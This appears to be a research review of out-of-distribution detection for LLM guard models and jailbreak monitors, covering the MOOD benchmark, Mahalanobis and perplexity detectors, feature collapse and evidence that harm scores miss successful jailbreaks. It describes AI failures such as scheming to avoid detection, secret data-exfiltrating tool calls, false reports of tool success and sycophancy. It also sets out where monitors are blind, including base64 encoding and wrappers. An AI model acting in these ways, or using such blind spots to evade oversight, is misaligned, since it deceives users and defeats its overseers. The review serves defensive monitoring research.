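A developer without examples of unseen attacks can still run an experiment that keeps some known failures out of training. This is hard with an off-the-shelf guard model, a classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe conversations to flag unsafe ones, because its training data may already include any published attack. Researchers could invent new attacks for the test, but developers would probably train the next generation of guard models on them.

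*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guard models on 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 newly written ones. The most accurate model overall, Qwen3Guard-8B, classified 91.0% of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. Young suggests that the model may have trained on the published prompts, but adds that the results can't prove it. The new prompts also looked less harmful, so a model that had seen neither set could still do worse on them. Many presented a request as business or research, and one was just a question about which security mechanisms protect against social engineering.

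### How MOOD keeps failures unseen

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, avoid the problem by training their own monitors on restricted data. In their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a monitor may use only a pretrained language model and MOOD's training set. That set has 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe and about 534,000 general instruction-following examples. The prompts in the labelled conversations come from HH-RLHF, a public dataset for training helpful and harmless chatbots. A language model wrote answers with varying degrees of harmful intent, and a second model rated their harm, which determined the labels.

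The training set excludes seven kinds of failure that appear in the tests. The last column of the table comes from a leakage audit, in which a language model judged whether sampled training conversations matched a description of each failure.

| Failure | What happens | Test conversations | Labelled training conversations that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | The user hides a harmful request, for instance in a code, and the model answers it | 583 | 2.9% |
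| Missing tools | The model claims that a failed or impossible function call succeeded | 1,458 | 1.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | The model secretly makes a call, such as emailing out the user's data | 1,488 | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | The model writes code with security holes | 1,998 | 0.6% |
| Scheming | The model's written reasoning plans harm and ways to avoid detection | 1,006 | 0.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | The model flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 2,203 | 0.3% |
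| Controlling | The model subtly steers the user into self-damaging behaviour | 1,499 | 7.8% |

The first four sets have unusual prompts. In the other three, the prompts resemble those in training and only the answers are unusual.

Feng and colleagues attribute most of the training matches to errors by the judge. But the examples they show in detail are all test conversations that the judge rejected, rightly or wrongly, not training conversations that it accepted. If the 2.9% figure were accurate, the labelled training data would contain about 2,500 jailbreaks. The highest figure, 7.8%, is for the failure that the guard model later detected best. The audit therefore makes large-scale leakage unlikely for most of the sets, but leaves some doubt about the controlling conversations.

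The models' pretraining data probably included descriptions of many of these failures. Feng and colleagues argue that this matters little, because models learn which behaviour counts as unsafe mainly in later training.

The monitors in MOOD read the whole conversation, including the model's answer, so they can detect a well-disguised jailbreak from the harmful answer it produces. Their jailbreak recall is therefore not comparable with that of a detector that reads only the prompt.

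### The monitors and the combined score

Feng and colleagues compared five kinds of monitor:

- **Guard model.** A pretrained model, fine-tuned on the labelled conversations, outputs a score for how likely a conversation is to be unsafe.
- **Ensemble.** Five guard models score the conversation, and the highest score counts. The hope is that they will disagree on unfamiliar conversations and that at least one will raise an alarm.
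- **Perplexity.** A language model trained to predict safe conversations measures how surprising each token is, and the average is the score.
- **Mahalanobis distance.** The detector measures a conversation's distance from the safe training conversations, using activations from the guard model's final hidden layer at the last token.
- **Instruction-tuned judge.** A model trained only to follow general instructions reads a written set of principles and rates the conversation from 0 to 100. A second prompt asks how uncertain it is.

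They set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 2,160 safe conversations of the familiar kind, or about 22.

To combine a guard model with an OOD detector, they add the scores:

S_combined = S_guard + λ S_OOD.

The weight λ is needed because Mahalanobis distances typically run from 50 to 100, while guard scores are much smaller. Feng and colleagues choose the largest λ that does not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations at the 1% false positive rate. This gives the OOD detector as much influence as that condition allows, and the choice does not use any of the seven held-out sets. When they use both OOD detectors, they first put the two scores on a common scale and average them.

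The invented scores below illustrate the effect the sum can have. We set λ to 0.1 and the threshold to 1 for the guard model's score alone and 7 for the sum.

| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Combined score | Flagged by guard alone | Flagged by combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and safe | −4 | 60 | 2 | No | No |
| Familiar and unsafe | 4 | 65 | 10.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Jailbreak far from the training data | −1 | 90 | 8 | No | Yes |
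| Jailbreak close to the training data | −1 | 65 | 5.5 | No | No |
| Harmless but very unusual | −5 | 130 | 8 | No | Yes |

The rule for choosing λ takes no account of conversations like the last one, because it uses only familiar data.

### Recall on the held-out failures

The main results use Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. The table gives recall at the 1% false positive rate.

| Test set | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
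|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
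| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The average includes the familiar unsafe set. On the seven held-out sets alone, recall rises from 31.3% to 39.2%, a slightly larger gain than the average shows, from a lower starting point. Recall improves most on jailbreaks. The guard model alone caught about 270 of 583, and combining it with both detectors caught about 408.

That is the best evidence so far that measuring unfamiliarity can help with unseen jailbreaks, but MOOD has no harmless conversations in the same styles as the jailbreaks. A coded birthday greeting or an innocent role play might also have been flagged. This concern is realistic because Fomin found that 28–44% of the most important features in probes for malicious prompts were dataset-specific shortcuts. Feng and colleagues did check that the test conversations overlap with the training data in length and reading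 difficulty, which rules out the crudest shortcuts.

No method caught even 20% of the insecure code or of either kind of deceptive function call. The guard model may have learned from training that function calls are safe. Perplexity has a different weakness, because it averages over the whole conversation. If 10 tokens in a false claim have a perplexity of 50 and the other 190 tokens have 5, the average is only 7.25. If flattery instead raises half of the 200 tokens to 15, the average is 10, although no single token is as surprising as those in the false claim.

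The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model, averaging 37.1%, because its five members gave highly correlated scores. The instruction-tuned judge averaged 18.2%, although its 14.7% on hidden tool calls was the best result on that set. It sometimes gave safe conversations very bad ratings, which forced a strict threshold. On the other five models that Feng and colleagues tested, the judge's recall was zero on every set. Tied ratings could explain this. If more than 1% of safe conversations get the worst possible rating, no threshold can meet the 1% limit and still flag anything.

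The gain from the OOD detectors also depends on the threshold and the model. At a 0.5% false positive rate, using both detectors raised average recall on Gemma 2 9B by only 1.8 points, from 33.7% to 35.5%. On Gemma 2 27B, using both raised recall at the 1% rate only from 40.4% to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect they trained the 27B model poorly, because they used the same settings for every size. On the other four models, the gain was between 5 and 8 points.

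### A small monitor against a large one

Feng and colleagues also compared OOD detection with using a bigger guard model. A monitor with both detectors, built on the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, had an average recall of 36.7%. A guard model built on the 32-billion-parameter version, about 20 times larger, reached 36.0% alone. The small monitor still takes much less compute. Perplexity requires a second fine-tuned model, but the Mahalanobis distance reuses the guard model's activations.

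The small monitor's lead comes from one test set, the scheming conversations, where it caught 43.3% against the large guard model's 24.8%. On the other six held-out sets, the large model was slightly ahead, averaging 29.1% against 27.6%. The result also doesn't hold for the Gemma family, where Gemma 2 2B with both detectors averaged 34.8%, below the 9B guard model at 38.8% and the 27B one at 40.4%. Adding OOD detection can therefore help as much as a large increase in model size, but it doesn't do so reliably.

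### False alarms in Swahili

Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili to measure false alarms on unfamiliar benign inputs. They kept the thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table again shows results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Monitor | Average recall | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard with judge's uncertainty | 41.2% | 1.1% |
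| Guard with perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard with both OOD detectors | 45.7% | 97.8% |
| Guard with Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

Perplexity looks like the better bargain here. Replacing it with Mahalanobis distance adds 1.7 points of recall and 87.5 points of false alarms.

MOOD has no harmful Swahili conversations, so the guard model's perfect score does not show that it can judge Swahili. A guard model that rated everything in Swahili as safe would have done equally well. This matters because *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) cites several benchmarks on which guardrails often perform worse outside English. The multilingual test of T3 by Ganguly and colleagues had the opposite gap, with no harmless non-English prompts. A detector needs to be tested on both harmful and harmless prompts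 in each language, because otherwise it could score perfectly by accepting or rejecting everything in that language.

Twenty examples can make such a difference because Mahalanobis distance divides by the variation in the benign data. Suppose 10,000 benign activations have a variance of 1 along some direction, and Swahili conversations lie 100 units from the mean in that direction. Their scaled distance is 100. Adding 20 Swahili examples to the benign data raises the variance to about 21, which is a standard deviation of about 4.6, so the scaled distance falls to about 22.

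But the larger variance also applies to attacks. After the repair, a harmful Swahili conversation no longer stands out for its language, so detection depends more on a guard model whose recall in Swahili nobody has measured. The average recall of 44.8% after the repair comes from the original test sets, so it doesn't measure this drawback.

### Whether repairs can keep pace

The amount of data needed for languages looks manageable. *ShareChat* (2025), a dataset of conversations shared from five chatbot platforms, contains 95 languages, though most of the conversations are in English. Twenty examples for each of the other 94 languages would be only 1,880 conversations. Some repairs might cover several languages. *CREST* (2025) describes a guard model trained on 13 widely used languages that supports over 100, although distant languages with little training data remain difficult. A guard model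 is a different kind of detector, so this is only a hint that Mahalanobis distance could benefit in the same way.

The remaining errors still raise the overall false positive rate. If 5% of traffic were in languages that the monitor treated like Swahili, that rate would be about 5.9% before the repair and 1.3% after it. These estimates optimistically assume that the other 95% resembles the calibration data. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate on curated instructions produced a higher rate on WildChat's real conversations in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

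Developers can also easily list languages in advance, but they can't list all the new subjects, document formats and software tools that users will bring to a chatbot. They would discover most of these through false alarms, and someone would have to check that the flagged conversations were harmless before adding them. If 20 examples are enough to make Swahili look ordinary, 20 attacks mislabelled as harmless might make a new jailbreak look ordinary too.

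Adding examples of a missed attack can also lower a detector's recall on other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues tested this on MTK, the rank-based detector. They replaced 200 of its 800 malicious references with prompts in the style of SAA, the optimised-suffix attack, and reset the threshold for a 5% false positive rate. On Llama-3, recall on SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average recall on the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, recall on SAA fell from 43.8% to 32.4%, and the average for the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Replacing the same references with ordinary harmful prompts lowered that average only to 41.7%, so most of the drop came from the SAA examples. A developer therefore has to retest every known attack each time they add examples.

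### Where the activations lie

To see why Mahalanobis distance helps with some failures more than others, Feng and colleagues plotted activations from the Qwen2.5 32B guard model along their two main directions of variation. They used 200 conversations from each test set. The familiar conversations fell mostly along a single line, with safe ones towards one end and unsafe ones towards the other. Sycophantic and controlling conversations also lay along this line, but the deceptive function calls and insecure code lay far from it.

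Feng and colleagues report that the distance score helped least with failures on the axis, because their activations already resembled familiar ones. The gain was smallest in relative terms, but not in percentage points.

| Failure | Position | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme sycophancy | On the axis | 55.7% | 62.2% | 6.5 | 12% |
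| Controlling | On the axis | 86.3% | 92.5% | 6.2 | 7% |
| Missing tools | Off the axis | 0.6% | 3.6% | 3.0 | About 500% |
| Hidden tool calls | Off the axis | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4 | Infinite |
| Insecure code | Off the axis | 0.0% | 3.2% | 3.2 | Infinite |

The distance score caught only a few more of the failures that looked most unusual in the plot, possibly because the guard model rates these conversations as very safe, so even a large distance only cancels the low guard score. Gains were far larger for jailbreaks (22 points) and scheming (nearly 19) than for any failure in the table.

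The axis probably reflects the guard model's training, which required the last token's activation to separate safe from unsafe conversations. Networks can produce similar activations for inputs whose differences are irrelevant to the training task. But the training also made the distance score more useful. On Gemma 2 9B, combining the guard model with distances computed from the original pretrained model's last-token activations gave an average recall of 39.4%, barely above the guard model alone. Using distances from the fine-tuned guard model instead gave 44.8%. So although the detector fits its Gaussian only to safe conversations, its success here depended on activations shaped by labelled unsafe ones.

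### More varied training data

Commercial guard models train on many more kinds of failure than MOOD allows, and they might learn to recognise new kinds from that variety alone. To test this, Feng and colleagues added held-out sets to the guard model's training data and measured recall on the sets that remained unseen.

Some of the seven sets resemble one another, so a gain from adding more of them could come from similarity rather than variety. For example, adding the hidden tool calls raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. Feng and colleagues therefore compared two arrangements for each test set. In the first, they trained six guard models, each with one of the other sets added, and counted a failure as detected if any of the six flagged it. In the second, they trained one guard model with all six other sets added. Both arrangements benefit from similar sets, so an advantage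 for the single model would suggest that variety helps. The table gives the results for Gemma 2 9B.

| Unseen failure | Original guard model | Any of six models | One model with all six sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
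| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

The single model did much better on hidden tool calls and scheming, but not on most other failures. Feng and colleagues conclude that variety helps with some kinds of failure and that developers should not rely on it alone. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single model, though, because each of the six models may flag a different 1% of safe conversations, and their combined false positive rate could be as high as 6%. At equal false positive rates, the single model would probably look better.

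Varied data also raised average recall more than the OOD detectors did. Across the seven unseen failures, the model trained on six extra sets averaged 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both detectors. For jailbreaks, the detectors did better, with 70.0% compared with 61.2% for varied data. Feng and colleagues did not report a monitor that combined varied data with the detectors, so it is unclear whether the gains add up.

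The benefit of training on varied failures was also inconsistent across models. With the other sets in training, recall on scheming was at least 69% on all six models, but recall on hidden tool calls was 40.7% on Gemma 2 9B and only 0.5% on Qwen2.5 32B. On Gemma 2 27B, adding the six other kinds of failure left jailbreak recall almost unchanged at 49.4%.

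## When a new attack lands near familiar activations

On Gemma 2 9B, the guard model with both OOD detectors still missed 30% of MOOD's jailbreaks. A new attack can score like a benign prompt for three reasons, and each needs a different fix.

The attack may resemble ordinary requests in content. In a multi-turn attack, the kind that RCS mostly missed before training on examples, each message looks harmless by itself. A detector that reads only one message can't do well, because a harmless user could have sent the same one. It also needs evidence such as the rest of the conversation or the model's answer. Image classifiers similarly tend to mistake new categories for very similar familiar ones with high confidence, a weakness that *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes as the "familiarity trap".

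Another possible cause is feature collapse, in which the network computes nearly the same activation for prompts that differ in an important way. Or the activations may differ clearly, but the score measures a property other than the one that makes the attack succeed. Once a developer has examples of the attack, two checks help tell these causes apart.

| Cause of the miss | Can a careful reader tell the attack from a harmless prompt? | Can a classifier trained on the attack's activations? |
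|---|---|---|
| Ordinary content | No | No |
| Feature collapse | Yes | Not at the collapsed layer |
| Score measures the wrong property | Yes | Yes |

The checks can explain a miss only after it happens, and one classifier's failure doesn't prove that every classifier would fail. Attackers who adapt to a detector can look for the region where attacks score like benign prompts, so average results on fixed attacks don't bound the worst case.

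### A layer that drops the deciding coordinate

Suppose we describe every prompt with two numbers, x₁ for its subject and x₂ for how strongly it pushes the model to ignore its training. Among benign prompts, both follow N(0, 1). Attacks cover the same subjects, but their x₂ follows N(5, 1). A detector that flags x₂ above 2.33 catches 99.6% of attacks with a 1% false positive rate.

Now suppose that a layer outputs h = x₁ and drops x₂. Attacks and benign prompts then have the same distribution of h, so for any score s and threshold τ,

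P(s(h) > τ | attack) = P(s(h) > τ | benign).

Recall always equals the false positive rate, and AUROC is 0.5, whether the detector is a Mahalanobis distance, an autoencoder or a probe trained on a million labelled attacks. Qian and colleagues proved a limit of the same form for streams of p-values.

Exact collapse is probably rare. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) argues that language models map different prompts to different hidden states. But different activations can still be too close to separate. Suppose the layer shrinks x₂ to a hundredth of its size instead of dropping it. Mahalanobis distance divides by the spread of the benign data, which shrinks too, so shrinking alone doesn't affect detection. Detection gets worse when there is also unrelated variation in the same direction. If that variation has a standard deviation of 0.1, the gap between attacks and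 benign prompts is half a standard deviation, and recall at a 1% false positive rate falls from 99.6% to 3.4%.

Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, produced this kind of collapse in a small network. They trained it to separate two round clusters of points in a plane, and it squeezed the whole plane onto a line, so that a point that had been far from both clusters landed on top of one of them. They also proved that the training objective they studied, for a statistical model fitted on a network's features, directly rewards such squeezing.

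Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) give a more general explanation in *Domain Feature Collapse*. When a network learns to tell diseases apart in X-rays, features that identify an image as an X-ray don't help, because every training image is one. They prove that if a network keeps only the information needed to predict the class, its features contain no information about the domain. In their experiments, a detector built on a network trained on medical images accepted 53% of handwritten digits at a threshold that accepted 95% of medical images.

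The theorem assumes ideal compression. It is less relevant to language models, whose pretraining covers many domains, than to a guard model fine-tuned only to separate safe from unsafe conversations. In MOOD, such a model's activations fell mostly along a single axis. Fine-tuning still made the distance score more useful on average, so narrow training doesn't hide every new kind of failure.

Encoded text may be an example of collapse in language models. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) computed a harmfulness score from Llama-3.1-8B's attention that reached an AUROC of 0.985 on ordinary text. When they encoded the harmful and harmless prompts in base64, which turns text into strings of letters, digits and symbols, AUROC fell to 0.51. Two simple letter-substitution ciphers had the same effect. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, AUROC was 0.85 to 0.89,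 but the score could have been responding to the encoding, since a statistic based only on how often each character appears reached at least 0.997 on that test. The result doesn't prove that the model's internal state held no trace of the harm, because a classifier trained on encoded examples might still have separated the two groups.

### Remedies for collapse

Van Amersfoort and colleagues propose a network f that approximately preserves distances. For any two inputs x and y, it should satisfy

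a‖x − y‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ b‖x − y‖,

with a greater than zero. The lower limit rules out collapse. The layer that drops x₂ violates it, because two prompts that differ only in x₂ end up at distance zero. The upper limit stops small changes in the input from causing large jumps in the features.

With this constraint, one method's AUROC for telling everyday photographs from pictures of house numbers rose from 0.498 to 0.959, and another's rose from 0.876 to 0.958. The constrained and unconstrained versions used different network designs, so the constraint may not account for all of the improvement. It also has to be applied while the network is being trained, whereas a jailbreak detector normally reads a model that someone else has already trained.

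For text, it is also difficult to choose which distance to preserve. A harmless and a harmful request can share most of their words, as in Hua and colleagues' sniping pair, and a network that preserved differences in wording would keep them close together. Van Amersfoort and colleagues themselves note that distance between raw inputs means little for complex data such as images.

Yang, Kar and colleagues instead add features from a second, broadly pretrained network, which they leave unchanged. Their system measures an image's distance to its 50th-nearest training image in that network's feature space and rejects images that are too far away. A detector built on the specialised network then checks the rest. The results below suggest why they use two networks. Each figure is the share of unknown images missed at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

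| Features | Unknown images from other domains | Unknown classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly pretrained, left unchanged | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| Pretrained, then specialised | 38.9% | 61.8% |

The pretrained features almost solve the detection of foreign domains, but both feature sets miss most unknown classes from the familiar domain. A fluent jailbreak on an ordinary subject is more like one of these unknown classes than like a foreign domain, so an outside text encoder might help detect strange-looking attacks but do little against ordinary-looking ones.

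Another option is to use the model's output scores as well as its activations. The scores are computed from the last layer's activations, so they can't recover information that layer has lost. *CORE* (2026) explains that in image classifiers, the scores also reflect only the part of the activation that the classifier uses, so they can't reveal an outlier that the classifier confidently mislabels.

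### Reading several layers

Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer below, so a later layer's activations, taken across all tokens, can't contain information about the prompt that an earlier layer's lacked. A single token's activation can still become more informative with depth, because it takes in information from other tokens. Reading several layers helps if at least one of them makes the difference between attacks and benign prompts easy to measure.

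Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, looked for such a difference at eight depths in each of three models. They used the logit lens, which applies the model's final prediction step to an intermediate activation to get a probability for every possible next token. For each token at each layer, they then computed the entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p log p, which is high when the prediction is uncertain.

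Their best feature on two of the models, monotonicity, is the share of token-to-token steps in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. That direction is down for Llama and Qwen3 and up for Gemma. If entropy falls in seven of ten steps on Llama, the score is 0.7. The table gives the mean AUROC at a layer about 69% of the way through each model, against three sets of harmful prompts. The ordinary benign prompts come from two public collections. The other benign prompts are the harmless half of JailbreakBench, which is designed to resemble the harmful half.

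| Model | Ordinary benign prompts | Benign prompts resembling harmful ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.941 | 0.348 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.941 | 0.347 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.759 | 0.436 |

With the lookalike prompts, the score usually ranked the harmless prompt as more harmful. Nikolenko and colleagues conclude that the score captures how a prompt is put together, not whether it is harmful. They describe it as a comparison with a chosen benign set rather than an absolute detector.

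Some of the "benign" labels are debatable. One such prompt asks for an email requesting a user's login credentials, which is close to phishing. But doubtful labels alone would push AUROC towards 0.5, not well below it. Prompt length may be part of the explanation, since it affects entropy. Nikolenko and colleagues leave a comparison with simple length and topic baselines to future work, along with adaptive attacks and a detector that combines layers. The harmful prompts were mostly direct requests, and they didn't check whether any of them got a harmful answer, so the results are weak evidence about successful jailbreaks.

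Using more layers may not fix this. *TERM* (2026) measured a related quantity, attention entropy, at every layer of ten models. Harmful prompts were easier to separate from school mathematics problems than from harmless instructions. With harmless instructions as the benign set, AUROC for HarmBench stayed close to 0.5 in many Llama and Qwen layers, though a few did better. A developer who selects layers using an easy benign set could therefore be choosing those that best recognise mathematics.

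### The familiarity hypothesis

A detector can miss an attack even when the harmful content is present in the activations. Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, which concerns image classifiers that reject an image as new when its highest class score is low, suggests one way this can happen. Each class score is a weighted sum, Σ wⱼzⱼ, where zⱼ measures how strongly the image activates a learned feature, such as a wheel or a wing. The hypothesis is that these classifiers detect new objects mainly because familiar features are missing, rather than because they respond to new ones. Dietterich (2024) argues in *AI in Open Worlds* that we should expect this because supervised networks learn only the features they need to separate the known classes.

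In one network, Dietterich and Guyer found that familiar objects strongly activated about ten features on average, and new objects about six. Blurring familiar objects, which removes their features, made them hard to distinguish from new ones, and AUROC fell from 0.671 to 0.540. Dietterich and Guyer also predicted that a picture containing both a familiar and a new object would be classified as familiar, but did not test this.

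The same reasoning applies to a prompt that combines familiar benign features with a harmful one. If the prompt's familiarity score is F without the harmful feature, adding that feature at strength u changes the score to F + w_u u, where w_u is the feature's weight. A detector trained only on benign prompts gets no training signal to make w_u negative. If w_u is zero, the score doesn't change. The invented example below has three familiar features, each with a weight of 1, and flags prompts with a score below 2.

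| Prompt | Familiar features | Harmful feature | Score | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 3 | No |
| Harmless request on a new subject | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Attack in near-gibberish | 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 | 1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Fluent attack with ordinary features | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 3 | No |

The detector flags the near-gibberish because that text lacks ordinary features, not because it is harmful. It flags the harmless request on a new subject for the same reason.

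A distance score can rise when an activation contains an added feature, but with many dimensions the increase can be small compared with the normal variation among benign activations. Suppose the harmful feature moves an activation five standard deviations in one direction, which adds 25 to the squared Mahalanobis distance. If benign activations follow a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian, their squared distances average 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. At a threshold that flags 1% of benign activations, the extra 25 raises the share flagged to only about 2%. A score based on that one direction alone would catch 99.6%. In Dietterich and Guyer's tests, Mahalanobis distance did worse than the highest class score on all five datasets. On a set of everyday images, for example, its AUROC was 0.597, against 0.883 for the highest class score.

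### Measuring the wrong property

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that most OOD detection methods have this mismatch. An operator wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution, but distance scores measure whether its features are unusual, and confidence scores measure the classifier's uncertainty among the known labels. An ordinary photograph of two familiar objects can produce high uncertainty, and an unfamiliar texture can get a confident label.

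They identify two sources of error in distance scores. One is overlap between features. They trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The network had never needed the features that separate dogs from cats, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, close to chance. The other source is irrelevant features. On four larger image classifiers, keeping only the directions that best revealed a given set of outliers improved Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions depended on the outliers. In one network, those that helped most with one set made detection worse on two others, so a developer facing an unseen attack doesn't know which directions to keep.

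Several popular fixes don't solve the problem. Combining distance with confidence helped on some image sets but not others. Adding an "unknown" class worked only when its training examples resembled the outliers in the test. In one experiment, a classifier trained with cups and skyscrapers as the unknown class recognised bottles and cans as unknown, but not hamsters and mice, which looked more like porcupines, one of its known classes. Increasing scale improved detection slowly. On a difficult test with a very large pretrained network, even a linear classifier trained on the outliers themselves had an AUROC below 0.95. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features, but the test shows this only for linear methods.

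They make a similar case against density models. Suppose normal data follow N(0, 1) and outliers follow N(2, 1). Ranking points by their density under the correct model of the normal data gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the mean far below zero ranks larger values as more suspicious and reaches 0.92. Like a detector trained on known attacks, this wrong model would fail if the outliers lay on the other side of the normal data.

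One partial answer is to use the density ratio that a classifier learns from known attacks. Zhang and Wischik defend this ratio as a principled score in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. Li and colleagues agree that it is the right quantity, but nobody has the outlier density for unseen attacks. The work of Yang, Kar and colleagues suggests that a pretrained network could also help by supplying features that a specialised one has discarded, but it doesn't show which of those features matter for the next attack.

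The argument only partly applies to jailbreak detectors. A language model's activations contain much more than the features needed to separate a few classes, so overlap should be less of a problem than in the experiment with dogs, but irrelevant features are probably a bigger problem. A score that measures the wrong property can still be useful if attacks tend to have that property, as the OOD scores were for MOOD's jailbreaks.

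### Harmful requests and successful jailbreaks

Even a score that measures harm directly may not pick out the attacks that matter most. Luo and colleagues tested whether a score that detects harmful requests also detects successful jailbreaks. Their method inserts three learned vectors at a fixed position before the user's message and measures how strongly the prompt's last token attends to them in 20 of the model's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A classifier trained on 1,000 safe and 1,000 harmful prompts turns these measurements into a score. Without the fixed position, a jailbreak's added text would change where the measurement is taken as well as what it measures.

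The main test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, each in a plain version and in one of five wrappers, such as a role play or a claim of authority. Llama-3.1-8B answered the original prompts without the inserted vectors. Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3, then judged whether each answer was harmful.

| | Plain requests | Wrapped requests |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | 5% | 27% |
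| AUROC for harmful against harmless requests | 0.936 | 0.803 |
| AUROC for successful against failed attacks | 0.128 | 0.220 |

The wrappers made the requests look safer even though they made them more dangerous. Among the wrapped harmful requests, a successful attack scored higher than a failed one only 22% of the time (95% confidence interval 11% to 34%). The value for plain requests is based on only five successes.

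A plausible explanation for this reversal is that the model refuses when its internal signal of harm is strong, so the attacks that succeed tend to be those with a weak signal. Luo and colleagues hypothesize something similar, that wrapping weakens the features the score relies on and separately changes the processes that govern compliance.

At a threshold meant to flag 5% of benign prompts, the filter blocked 31 of the 73 failed attacks but only 4 of the 27 successful ones. An ordinary evaluation, which counts all 100 attacks, would give 35% recall, but recall on the successful attacks was 15%. The filter still blocked about 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would with the same number of false alarms. The reversed ranking accounts for about a quarter of the successful attacks that got through. About half of those that got through would have done so even without a wrapper,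 because the score was too weak to flag them.

Four other internal measurements gave the same reversal, with AUROCs from 0.145 to 0.248. One of them inserts nothing into the prompt, so the learned vectors aren't the cause. Attention heads in both the middle and late layers also ranked successful attacks below failed ones, so reading other layers didn't help. Llama Guard 3, applied to the prompt text, scored at chance (AUROC 0.507).

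The pattern varied between models. When Luo and colleagues computed the score from each model's own attention, AUROC for attack success was 0.078 on Qwen2.5-7B, which had only ten successful attacks, and 0.470 on Mistral-7B. Mistral had already answered 68% of the plain harmful requests, so the wrappers could change little.

They also tested seven established attack methods on Llama. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded and the score's AUROC for success, first with Llama Guard 3 as the judge and then with Qwen3-14B.

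| Attack | Success rate (Llama Guard 3) | AUROC for success (Llama Guard 3) | AUROC for success (Qwen3-14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 94% | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| PAIR | 52% | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 38% | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| AutoDAN | 34% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Many-shot | 18% | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| GCG | 17% | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| TAP | 16% | 0.31 | 0.21 |

The score never reliably predicted success, but successful attacks clearly tended to score lower than failed ones only for GCG and AutoDAN, whose AUROC confidence intervals were entirely below 0.5 with both judges. The success labels are also uncertain. On the wrapped requests, Qwen3-14B counted only 14 of the 27 successes, although the score's AUROC for success was still 0.220.

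The same measurements contain information about whether an attack succeeded, so feature collapse doesn't explain these misses. Luo and colleagues trained a new classifier on the measurements with success labels, and it reached an AUROC of 0.930 on the wrapped requests, 0.875 on a wrapper absent from training, and 0.725 on a separate collection of adversarial prompts. Transfer between the five wrappers is easier because they are all fixed templates around a shared set of requests. Kirch and colleagues tested success probes on more varied held-out methods, and those probes transferred less well.
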